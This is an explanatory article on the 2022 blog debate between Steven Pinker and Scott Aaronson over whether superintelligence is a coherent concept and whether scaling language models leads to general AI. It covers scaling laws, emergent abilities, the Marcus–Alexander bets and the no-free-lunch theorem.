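# The 2022 Pinker–Aaronson debate on whether "superintelligence" and AI scaling are coherent concepts

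## Who debated what in June and July 2022?

In June and July 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated artificial intelligence on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized. The debate started from the question of whether bigger versions of GPT-3, a program that writes text, would end up able to do all the intellectual work that people do, but most of what the two men wrote concerns the terms people usually use to ask it. Pinker held that "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not name anything real. Aaronson had no definition of either, but he thought that a machine could do things almost anyone would call superintelligent, and that whether somebody can build such a machine is an engineering question.

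### GPT-3, AGI and superintelligence

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a passage, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual text. The procedure then slightly changes adjustable numbers inside the network, called parameters, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. To produce new writing, the trained network assigns probabilities to possible continuations of what the user has typed, the program adds one of the likelier ones, and the process repeats.

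OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, announced GPT-3 in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described a network with 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the amount of training text as 300 billion tokens, the fragments of words in which such models handle language. At the average of 0.7 words to a token that Brown and colleagues report, this makes about 210 billion words. (In the debate Pinker said half a trillion, which is more than twice as much, though nothing he argued turns on the difference.)

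Earlier language programs typically needed thousands of labelled examples for every new task. GPT-3 often needed only a handful. A user could type a few solved sums followed by an unsolved one, and the most likely continuation was frequently the right answer, even though nothing inside the network had changed. Brown and colleagues tested this on 2,000 random addition problems of each length. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. When they searched the training text for the three-digit additions, they found only 17 of the 2,000, so memorization can't explain much of the score. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry the one, which suggested to them that the network was attempting the calculation.

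GPT-3 also did well on less mechanical tasks. It scored 65% on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, while college applicants averaged 57%. Brown and colleagues also asked people to judge whether short news articles were written by journalists or by GPT-3. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

GPT-3 failed in odd ways. It could not reverse the letters of a word, and it did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In longer passages it lost coherence and contradicted itself, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt if you put it in the fridge. In 2022, people could easily find evidence that GPT-3 was impressive and evidence that it was not. Other notable AI systems by then included DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written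 descriptions, and LaMDA, a conversational model from Google.

None of these systems was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and neither Pinker nor Aaronson thought any of them was. An AGI is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level or above. General intelligence is the ability of one system to solve many kinds of problems, and the two men disputed whether it is a real property. OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

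A superintelligence would be well beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and deliberately left open how anyone might build it. Both definitions describe what the machine would achieve but not the parts that would let it do so. Aaronson was content with this, but Pinker objected to it.

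### The two men

Pinker is Johnstone Family Professor of Psychology at Harvard, and much of his research and several of his popular books are about language. He has long defended the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is computation and that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. His position in the debate therefore doesn't come from a belief that machines can't think. In his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, written a few years earlier, he welcomed artificial intelligence as proof that knowledge, reason and purpose need no immaterial soul or miraculous brain tissue.

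In the same essay he dismissed the fear of an AI takeover, arguing that being smart is different from wanting to dominate and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would hardly put it in charge of the world untested. He also described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets" and wondered in passing whether general intelligence was a coherent concept.

Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and by 2022 he had worked on the theory of quantum computing for about two decades. In mid-June 2022, shortly before the debate, he announced in a blog post, *OpenAI!*, that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI on the theoretical foundations of AI safety, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want without also doing harm. He would still spend 30% of his time running his quantum research centre in Austin.

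Aaronson acknowledged that he had come to the subject late. He had started his PhD in AI before switching to quantum computing. In 2008 he published a post called "The Singularity Is Far", and for some fifteen years he kept his distance from people who warned of an AI catastrophe, mostly because he did not see what anyone could do about it yet. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 changed that. He had not predicted that such impressive systems would exist by 2022, and he thought a scientist should adapt when reality clearly surprises him. He was therefore a new recruit at OpenAI, which made GPT-3, when he argued about it with Pinker, and he mentioned this in the debate. His year of leave was later extended, and in a 2024 interview with The Texas Orator he spoke of being on leave for "a couple of years".

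### From an email circle to two blog posts

Aaronson (2022) writes in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that the debate began in a private email exchange about the future of language models between him, Pinker and four other people. The exchange included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who regularly prompted GPT models into silly mistakes and published the results. It also included Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who was then publicly arguing with Marcus about how capable larger models would become.

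Aaronson sorted the six by whether GPT-3's blunders or its abilities impressed them more. He put Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter in the first group, and Alexander and himself in the second. Hofstadter does not fit neatly, since he also said that he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

Pinker wrote up his thoughts as an essay and asked whether "either of the Scotts" would like to publish it. Aaronson offered to publish it with his own response and Pinker's reply. All three texts appeared on 27 June 2022.

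Pinker's essay opens by separating two questions that people often conflate. The first, from cognitive science, is whether humans think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and he thought the evidence was against it. The second, from engineering, is whether making these models larger is the way to build better, humanlike AI. He considered this question "probably ill-conceived" if the aim was AGI. Aaronson passed quickly over the first question and focused on Pinker's judgement about AGI, which he took to be their only substantive disagreement. His response is built around an imaginary artificial Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. In his reply, Pinker criticized this example and then explained how he thought a vague idea of intelligence was affecting the study of AI safety.

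The post drew about 300 comments. Aaronson wrote several of the early ones, including the first, and these are in effect a fourth round of the debate. Davis also commented, arguing a position close to Pinker's.

The second post, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), followed on 21 July. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's who had written for the blog before, had published an answer to Pinker that drew on Pinker's own defence of intelligence testing, and Aaronson passed her question on to him. The post contains Pinker's reply, followed by another response. Pinker then sent further replies. Aaronson quoted two long passages from them in the second and third comments under the post and answered each there, so some of Pinker's arguments are easy to miss. In the 23rd comment, Aaronson returned to a question from Pinker's July text about what the IQ of GPT-3 could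 possibly be.

A commenter in that thread, signing as Max, mistakenly attributes to Pinker a passage that Aaronson wrote in the second comment, just below a quotation from Pinker. In the passage, Aaronson says he sees no reason in physics or logic why superintelligence could never exist. Max concludes from it that Pinker has more or less given up his position.

### Common ground and the point in dispute

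Six comments into the June thread, a reader asked what precisely the two sides disagreed about. The question was fair, since Aaronson himself had joked that both camps were saying the same sentence with its halves swapped. Each camp ended with the half it cared about. One half was that GPT-3 is astonishing and has refuted confident predictions that nothing of the kind would work. The other was that GPT-3 is only an engine for predicting text, which will run with any absurd premise and does not model the world as people do.

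The joke fits what Pinker wrote reasonably well. He called GPT-3 "unquestionably awesome" at extrapolating text and admitted that such networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. Aaronson never claimed that GPT-3 understood the world the way humans do.

Pinker and Aaronson also both assumed that the brain computes. In the July thread, Aaronson pointed out that Pinker had never questioned whether a computer could in principle carry out the same computations. Both thought a successful AI need not work like a human mind, and each gave the example of the airplane, which flies without copying a bird.

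The remaining disagreement was about intelligence itself. Pinker defined it as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and held that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He thought an intelligent system is a set of mechanisms that does particular things in particular ways, so progress in AI would bring better and better gadgets, not general intelligence or superintelligence.

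Aaronson conceded that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. He argued that none was needed, because he could describe a machine that almost everyone would agree to call superintelligent. The remaining questions were whether such a machine can exist and how long it would take to build. He did not claim to know the answers, and allowed that it might take thousands of years or never happen.

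Pinker and Aaronson argued about whether superintelligence is a "coherent" concept, but for some weeks they did not notice that they meant different things by the word. Aaronson explained in July that by coherent he basically meant "we could recognize it if we saw it". Pinker thought a coherent concept has to correspond to a single real phenomenon, and he was willing to grant that people might recognise a superintelligence on sight, as they would Superman.

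## What does it mean to scale a language model, and what was it expected to achieve?

Aaronson wanted to treat superintelligence as a question for engineers, and the plan under debate in 2022 was scaling, which means making a language model larger and training it on more data with more computing power, while keeping its basic design the same. Part of the case for scaling came from measurements of how well networks of different sizes predict text, which were surprisingly regular. The rest was a much shakier inference that better prediction would lead to new abilities, and that new abilities would lead to AGI.

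### What the scaling laws measure

Researchers measure a quantity called the loss. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text the network hasn't seen before. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

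Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of GPT-3's general type with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, given enough text and training time, the loss follows a simple formula:

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Nc is a constant, about 88 trillion, whose value depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a drop of about 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for text and computing power. Ten times as much text cuts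 the loss by about 20%, and ten times as much computing power, used optimally, cuts it by about 11%.

The 16% figure is easier to judge if we turn the loss back into probabilities. For a network the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3, which means that the network typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 10%. For one the size of GPT-3, the loss is 1.6 and the probability is about 20%, so the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that so impressed Aaronson roughly doubled the probability. This is a rough illustration, since GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger than anything Kaplan and colleagues measured, and the formula assumes unlimited text.

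Some evidence also supports the idea that one can leave the design alone. Kaplan and colleagues varied the proportions of their networks, making some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide, and the loss changed by only a few percent as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. But all of these networks were Transformers, so the experiments didn't test Pinker and Marcus's suspicion that some quite different mechanism would do better.

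The formula is also only a fit to data. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to the ideal gas law, which people could use before anyone had derived it from the motion of molecules, and said they had no such derivation for their own formula. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. The curve also has to flatten somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas start to contradict each other at about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point.

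### The correction about data

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a fixed budget of computing power between a larger model and more text, but their estimate was wrong. With ten times the computing power, they advised, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems odd given their own exponents, since adding text lowers the loss faster than adding parameters does. Developers largely followed the advice. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, has 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

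Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and got a different answer. They fitted the loss with a formula that has separate terms for size and text,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The two exponents came out nearly equal, so model and text should grow in equal proportion: for ten times the computing power, about 3.2 times as much of each. They put the disagreement down partly to a technicality. A training procedure makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the network as it goes along, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for this whatever the length of the run, which made training on less text look less effective than it is. Many of their networks were also very small.

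To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. People now quote about 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb, a ratio that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rederives from the fact that the exponents are nearly equal. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By this rule, it should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many as it was.

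Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 models trained on about ten times more text than the rule recommends, and did very well. Training a smaller model on more text makes sense if many people will use it, because it is cheaper to run each time. Parameter counts, the usual way to talk about scale at the time of the 2022 debate, can therefore mislead badly, since a model with a quarter of the parameters can be better.

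### Which abilities come with a lower loss?

People want a language model that can add, translate or answer a legal question, but the scaling laws predict only its loss, not whether it can do any of these things. The loss is an average over enormous amounts of text, and most of the tokens are routine, so it hardly changes when a network learns long addition. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

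In the same month as the debate, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases where this seemed to have happened. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. On two- and three-digit arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Another example is MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems) that covers 57 subjects from law to mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

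One of their cases bears directly on Pinker and Marcus's argument. GPT-3 had trouble telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought this might be because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and also reads only from left to right, and it scored above chance. More scale was enough, without the change that GPT-3's developers had suggested. One case doesn't prove that every diagnosis of a missing mechanism is wrong, but it shows that inferring a missing mechanism from a failure is risky.

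The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and the model only gets credit if all five are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit this rises to 17%, and at 90% to 59%. The model's skill improves steadily, but a graph of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the results with scores that give partial credit, though they allowed that some of the jumps could be real.

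Wei and colleagues anticipated this objection. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were flat. But they didn't think the objection could fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice and errors can't accumulate. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports this view. It reports that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test starts to improve only once the loss has fallen below a certain level, even when the score is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which can vary smoothly.

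The arithmetic behind the objection is surely right, and it probably explains many of the published examples, though it doesn't seem to explain all of them. How this dispute is resolved may not matter much for the 2022 debate, since neither side could predict from the next model's loss what it would be able to do. Someone who wants a correct sum has little use for four correct digits out of five, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that a score is only meaningful in relation to whether the model has mastered the task.

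### Pinker's two questions

Pinker thought his scientific question, how people use language, was related to his engineering question, whether to build larger models. If a model can't do something people do, it can't be a good theory of how they do it, and if it fails at a task people find easy, it may lack a mechanism they have. But the two questions are separate, and his evidence was mostly about the scientific one. He said that babies' talk is nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. Children need people around them and a situation to make sense of (hearing children of deaf parents don't pick up speech from radio and television), whereas GPT-3 needs only text. People also use language to express what they intend, while GPT-3 extends a text.

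Pinker also wrote that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. His two figures for GPT-3 are roughly consistent. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, puts speech at about 150 words a minute. At that rate, for sixteen hours a day, half a trillion words would take about 9,500 years. GPT-3 actually trained on 210 billion words, which would take about 4,000 years. Pinker's conclusion still holds with this lower figure, because a child who heard non-stop talk for every waking hour of three years would hear at most 160 million words, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's total.

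That conclusion is about people, though. For an engineer, needing a thousand times more text than a child hears adds expense and becomes an obstacle only if the text runs out. On the engineering question, Pinker mostly relied on Marcus and Davis, particularly their view that huge training sets can at best make up for the lack of a "world model", an internal representation of how things are and what causes what.

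### Blunders and bets

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had continued absurdly. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. GPT-3 came out a few months later and did better, so Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, looked for new failures. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a bad cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit.

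These examples were the memorable ones from a set of 157 tests, which Marcus and Davis published in full. GPT-3 succeeded on 71 (45%), failed on 70 and gave answers they classed as flawed on the other 16. They had chosen the problems while trying to make it fail.

In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander thought he saw a cycle in which Marcus lists things a model can't do, the next model does them, and Marcus finds others. Alexander ran the old prompts through the latest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was, and, by his scoring, four and a half of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He expected the cycle to continue, with a bigger model of basically the same kind correcting the current mistakes within a year or two.

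Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they reran the whole set as 80 tests. The new version succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% for the 2020 version. It was less prone to bizarre tangents, but it got some things wrong that the old one had got right. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the 2020 version answered seven and the 2022 version answered five. Davis and Marcus's objection is sound, but with samples of this size a five-point gap could easily be chance, so the rerun doesn't establish that progress was slow any more than Alexander's six prompts establish that it was fast.

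Neither test was really about scale, either. Alexander called the new version bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on people's judgements of its answers. Some people suspected that OpenAI had also patched specific prompts. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT 3* (2022) describes a nonsensical question about Donald Trump's tweets that had previously produced wild answers and now produced the same sensible one every time. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of his prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had just patched the famous ones.

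Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the important question was whether the same general kinds of failure, in reasoning about physical objects, time or causes, would recur in new sentences, and that the particular sentences were irrelevant. He offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find lots of such failures within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and if GPT-4 had basically the same design with more data.

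Alexander turned it down because he expected Marcus to win. Both men thought the next model would be better and would still make silly mistakes, but they disagreed about whether the improvement would stop short of human level. In *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, Alexander argued that nothing in the record suggested it would. GPT-2, with about a billion parameters, reasoned badly, and GPT-3, with about a hundred billion, reasoned noticeably better. The brain has a hundred trillion, on what he called the irresponsible estimate. He put the old prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model. One child is a small sample, but his point was conceptual. Alexander suspected that enough pattern-matching becomes world-modelling, while Marcus thought world-modelling was a separate ability that somebody would have to build in. Test scores can't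 easily settle this, since they would rise for a while on either view.

Alexander then gave five probabilities. He was 97% confident that before 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better, and 66% confident that there would be one that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The other three were about whatever system people eventually agree to call AGI. He gave a 90% chance that it would be a descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3, 66% that it would also do without the deliberately added symbolic machinery that Marcus recommends, and only 40% that it would need no further paradigm shift, only additions like sensors and a longer memory for text. The leading defender of scaling in this argument therefore thought it more likely than not that scaling alone would fall short. Aaronson remarked at the time that Alexander's and Marcus's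 probabilities were much closer together than their rhetoric.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reports that it answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly. By then the prompts were famous and probably in the training text, but GPT-4 did just as well when one reader reworded a couple of them. Marcus said there could be zero doubt that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, which nearly settles the 97% forecast. He also complained that it could not understand the word "third", and readers caught it misidentifying the third word of a sentence. The two men's predictions about GPT-4 were compatible, and both came true.

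Alexander did make a $100 bet about image generation with a reader called Vitor. DALL-E 2 was good at including the things a user asked for but bad at relating them correctly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would take real understanding. They agreed on five such descriptions, and Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available system got at least three of them exactly right, with ten attempts at each.

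After three months, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Readers objected, a team of professional raters gave Imagen one out of five, and he withdrew the claim. DALL-E 3 scored two in January 2024. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five at the first attempt. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the agreed judge ruled in Alexander's favour.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that image models had mastered composition. He asked GPT-4o for a line of characters that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), Davis's retest from the same month, describes GPT-4o as very substantially better than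 it had been the previous November, but with room for improvement. Alexander also found a prompt that GPT-4o failed.

Alexander was clearly right on the narrow question, since people who thought that these errors marked a boundary were wrong about where it was. He was less right about how the errors would go away. In 2022 he imagined that a DALL-E 3 would arrive in a year or two, much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and solve everything. He would have lost the bet if he had relied on the real DALL-E 3, and he won with a language model that can also make pictures, so this isn't a clean case of the same design succeeding because it got larger.

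### Costs, text and what came next

Most people in the debate discussed scale without asking what it would cost. The main exception is Barak's post, which he linked in the comments under the June debate. He argued that almost every graph of performance against model size uses a logarithmic axis for size, so a model ten times larger is usually somewhat better, but nowhere near ten times better. He thought this made a sudden leap less likely. If a company manages to build a virtual sixth-grader by scaling, he wrote, then a year later we should expect a virtual seventh-grader, not a virtual Einstein.

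Barak's other point was that the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size. A model that is 100 times larger does about 100 times more computation per token and, by the Chinchilla rule, needs 100 times more tokens, so it costs 10,000 times as much to train. He started from about $5 million for GPT-3. At 2022 prices, a model with 10 trillion parameters would then cost about $50 billion, and one with 100 trillion, Alexander's speculative figure for the brain, about $5 trillion. Barak guessed that somewhere in this range a model might be able to do the work of an above-average employee in many jobs. He called the numbers very rough, and later developers avoided much of the expense by training smaller models for longer, but the estimates do show why developers could not simply keep making models many times larger.

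At 20 tokens per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter model would also need 200 trillion tokens of text, nearly 700 times what GPT-3 was trained on. Barak wrote that developers had nearly "maxed out" the available supply, and suggested that they might also turn to video, images and computer-generated simulations. Supply was still a concern at the end of 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Will scaling work* as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic opens by warning that good text will run out the following year.

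Barak thought useful general AI was achievable but would take "more than sheer scale". A model that is right 95% of the time at each step will complete twenty steps in a row without a mistake only about 36% of the time. He suggested that a model would need to use computing power on words it thinks as well as words it says, and that it might have to produce ten or a hundred candidate answers and pick the best, perhaps with the help of a second model trained by reinforcement learning.

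This is quite close to what happened. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program or another model judges the result, and the training procedure makes steps like those that led to success more likely. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the ability of newer "reasoning models" to carry out long tasks to large-scale reinforcement learning, combined with search while the model is working on an answer. Developers also built agents, programs that let a model act, observe the result and act again, for example by running the code it has just written. These methods ease the shortage of text because a model produces new training material as it attempts problems.

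Whether these methods count as scaling depends on how strictly the word is used. Kaplan and colleagues related the loss to parameters, text and the computing power used in training. Their formulas don't include the computing power spent on answering a question, and reinforcement learning replaces the goal of predicting text with that of getting something right. The methods that dominate in 2026 therefore go beyond scaling in the strict 2022 sense. They continue it in a looser sense, since developers still spend more computing power on the same broad kind of network, and the new methods seem to need a large model. Wei and colleagues had already found that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

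The outcome doesn't fit neatly into Pinker's version of the engineering question either. He had contrasted scaling up with adding different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge or a system for logical reasoning. Marcus had recommended building a logic engine into the network, and nobody did. But an agent that looks things up in a database and runs its own code uses separate mechanisms of roughly the kind Pinker had in mind, and it can do so because a scaled-up text predictor became good enough to operate them.

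## If intelligence depends on goals and surroundings, can there be a general kind?

Pinker would probably describe an agent that looks things up in a database and runs its own code as a good gadget made of other gadgets. He could describe any later system the same way, because his case against general intelligence doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. It starts from his definition of intelligence. In the essay that Aaronson published in June 2022, it goes roughly like this:

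1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so it has to come from outside the system, for example from an engineer or from natural selection.
3. No physical system knows all the laws of the world it inhabits, down to the last flap of a butterfly's wing.
4. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
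5. So there will be no AGI, superintelligence or "wonder algorithm", only better and better gadgets.

"Using information" is Pinker's shorthand for performing computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities in the world. "Attaining a goal" is his shorthand for balancing several goals that trade off against each other. In his basketball example, a strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that is smart under the NBA's professional rules can be stupid under college rules.

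### Strategies and the systems that produce them

Pinker's premises are hard to dispute. Nobody in the debate thought a machine could know everything, and the idea that reason alone doesn't supply goals goes back to David Hume, whom Pinker mentions. The problem is his inference from these premises that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments".

Andrew Gauthier, who commented under the June post, thought Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that comes up with it. In basketball, two goals (winning and losing) and two sets of rules (college and professional) make four combinations, and each may need its own strategy. One player can handle all four, though by Pinker's count they would be four intelligences. A college player who turns professional must adjust to a more distant three-point line but keeps nearly everything else. A player who takes a bribe to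 lose needs to understand the game well to do it convincingly. Gauthier added that the same person can also drive, translate, babysit and empty a dishwasher, though not equally well.

Legg and Hutter (2007) give a similar example from chess in *Universal Intelligence*. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player because he could find a new strategy, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

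Pinker's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. They show that a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment, but they don't settle whether one system could find good strategies for a great many goals and environments. The premise that goals come from outside the system makes this easier to imagine, because someone could then give the same system a different goal.

Gauthier's reply doesn't establish that general intelligence exists. Pinker can answer that a basketball player's brain is itself a collection of mechanisms, which limit what the player can learn. Gauthier allowed that performance varies from one area to another but thought the overlap was large enough to justify a single concept. Researchers have to measure how large the overlap is, whether in people (where g summarizes it) or in machines. But Pinker's own account of "using information" suggests there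 should be some overlap, because logic, causes and statistics work the same way on a basketball court and in a kitchen. A system that got better at using them should therefore get better at many things.

Pinker also doubted that anyone would want such a system. He suggested building the best possible vehicle driver, translator or dishwasher-emptier, regardless of whether the driver would also be a good babysitter. Gauthier answered that even narrow jobs can require broad knowledge. He argued that a machine trained only on emptying dishwashers will fail when a cat is on the counter, a child is standing in the way or the sprinklers have gone off, while a machine that knows more about the world will cope. This is a reason to expect engineers to build broad systems even if all their customers want narrow ones. Barak noted in that thread that the same models were already good at completing both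 text and computer code. He proposed aiming at a "useful general intelligence", which he defined as a system that could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely.

Commenters on Aaronson's July post debated whether people are an example of general intelligence. Mateus Araújo pointed out that humans evolved to hunt and gather, not to build particle accelerators or study prime numbers, yet their basic abilities turned out to be enough for these too. Nick Nolan, who sided with Pinker, cited the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's view that human thinking rests on about five limited abilities, which deal with objects, agents, small numbers, geometry and social relations. Outside these, he said, people slow down and need aids such as writing. Bruce Smith replied that this list made superintelligence more plausible to him, because someone could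 build a machine with those five abilities and one more.

Nolan and Araújo are describing the same fact, that five simple abilities, with the help of pen and paper, have produced all of mathematics. If a collection of mechanisms can do that, then calling the mind a collection of mechanisms doesn't tell us how general it is.

Aaronson drew a historical comparison, imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a future device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what could be gained by bundling such different abilities, as if one "superpower" lay behind them all. The device can do all these things because it is a general-purpose computer, which can run any program.

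The comparison shows that one machine can do many unrelated tasks. It works less well as a model of general intelligence, because people have written a separate program for each task, and Pinker could call each program a gadget. A generally intelligent system would have to come up with the programs itself.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people who share Pinker's view think mathematics rules out general intelligence. Two essays from 2017 had already presented much of Pinker's case. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also argued that humans don't have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that we can only understand a problem-solving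 algorithm in relation to a specific problem. He supported this with the no-free-lunch theorem. Nolan brought up Chollet's essay in the July thread.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known form of the theorem in 1997. It is easiest to see in a small example. A bus can be late or not on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, which gives eight possible patterns. Someone sees what happens on Monday and Tuesday and has to guess Wednesday. The last two columns of the table show how two opposite guessing rules do on each pattern.

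| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Guess "same as Tuesday" | Guess "opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | late | late | right | wrong |
| late | late | on time | wrong | right |
| late | on time | late | wrong | right |
| late | on time | on time | right | wrong |
| on time | late | late | right | wrong |
| on time | late | on time | wrong | right |
| on time | on time | late | wrong | right |
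| on time | on time | on time | right | wrong |

Suppose the bus is late on Monday and Tuesday. Two of the eight patterns remain, one in which the bus is late on Wednesday and one in which it is on time, so any guess will be right in one of them. The same is true after any other pair of observations. Both rules therefore guess correctly in four of the eight patterns, and so would any other rule. In general, if we average over every possible problem, weighted equally, no learning method beats any other.

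*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws a careful conclusion from the theorem, which seems to rule out general intelligence when stated like that. The paper argues that a method can learn well only if it favours some patterns over others, so "general learning" always means learning across a particular range of problems. This is true, but it leaves open how wide that range can be.

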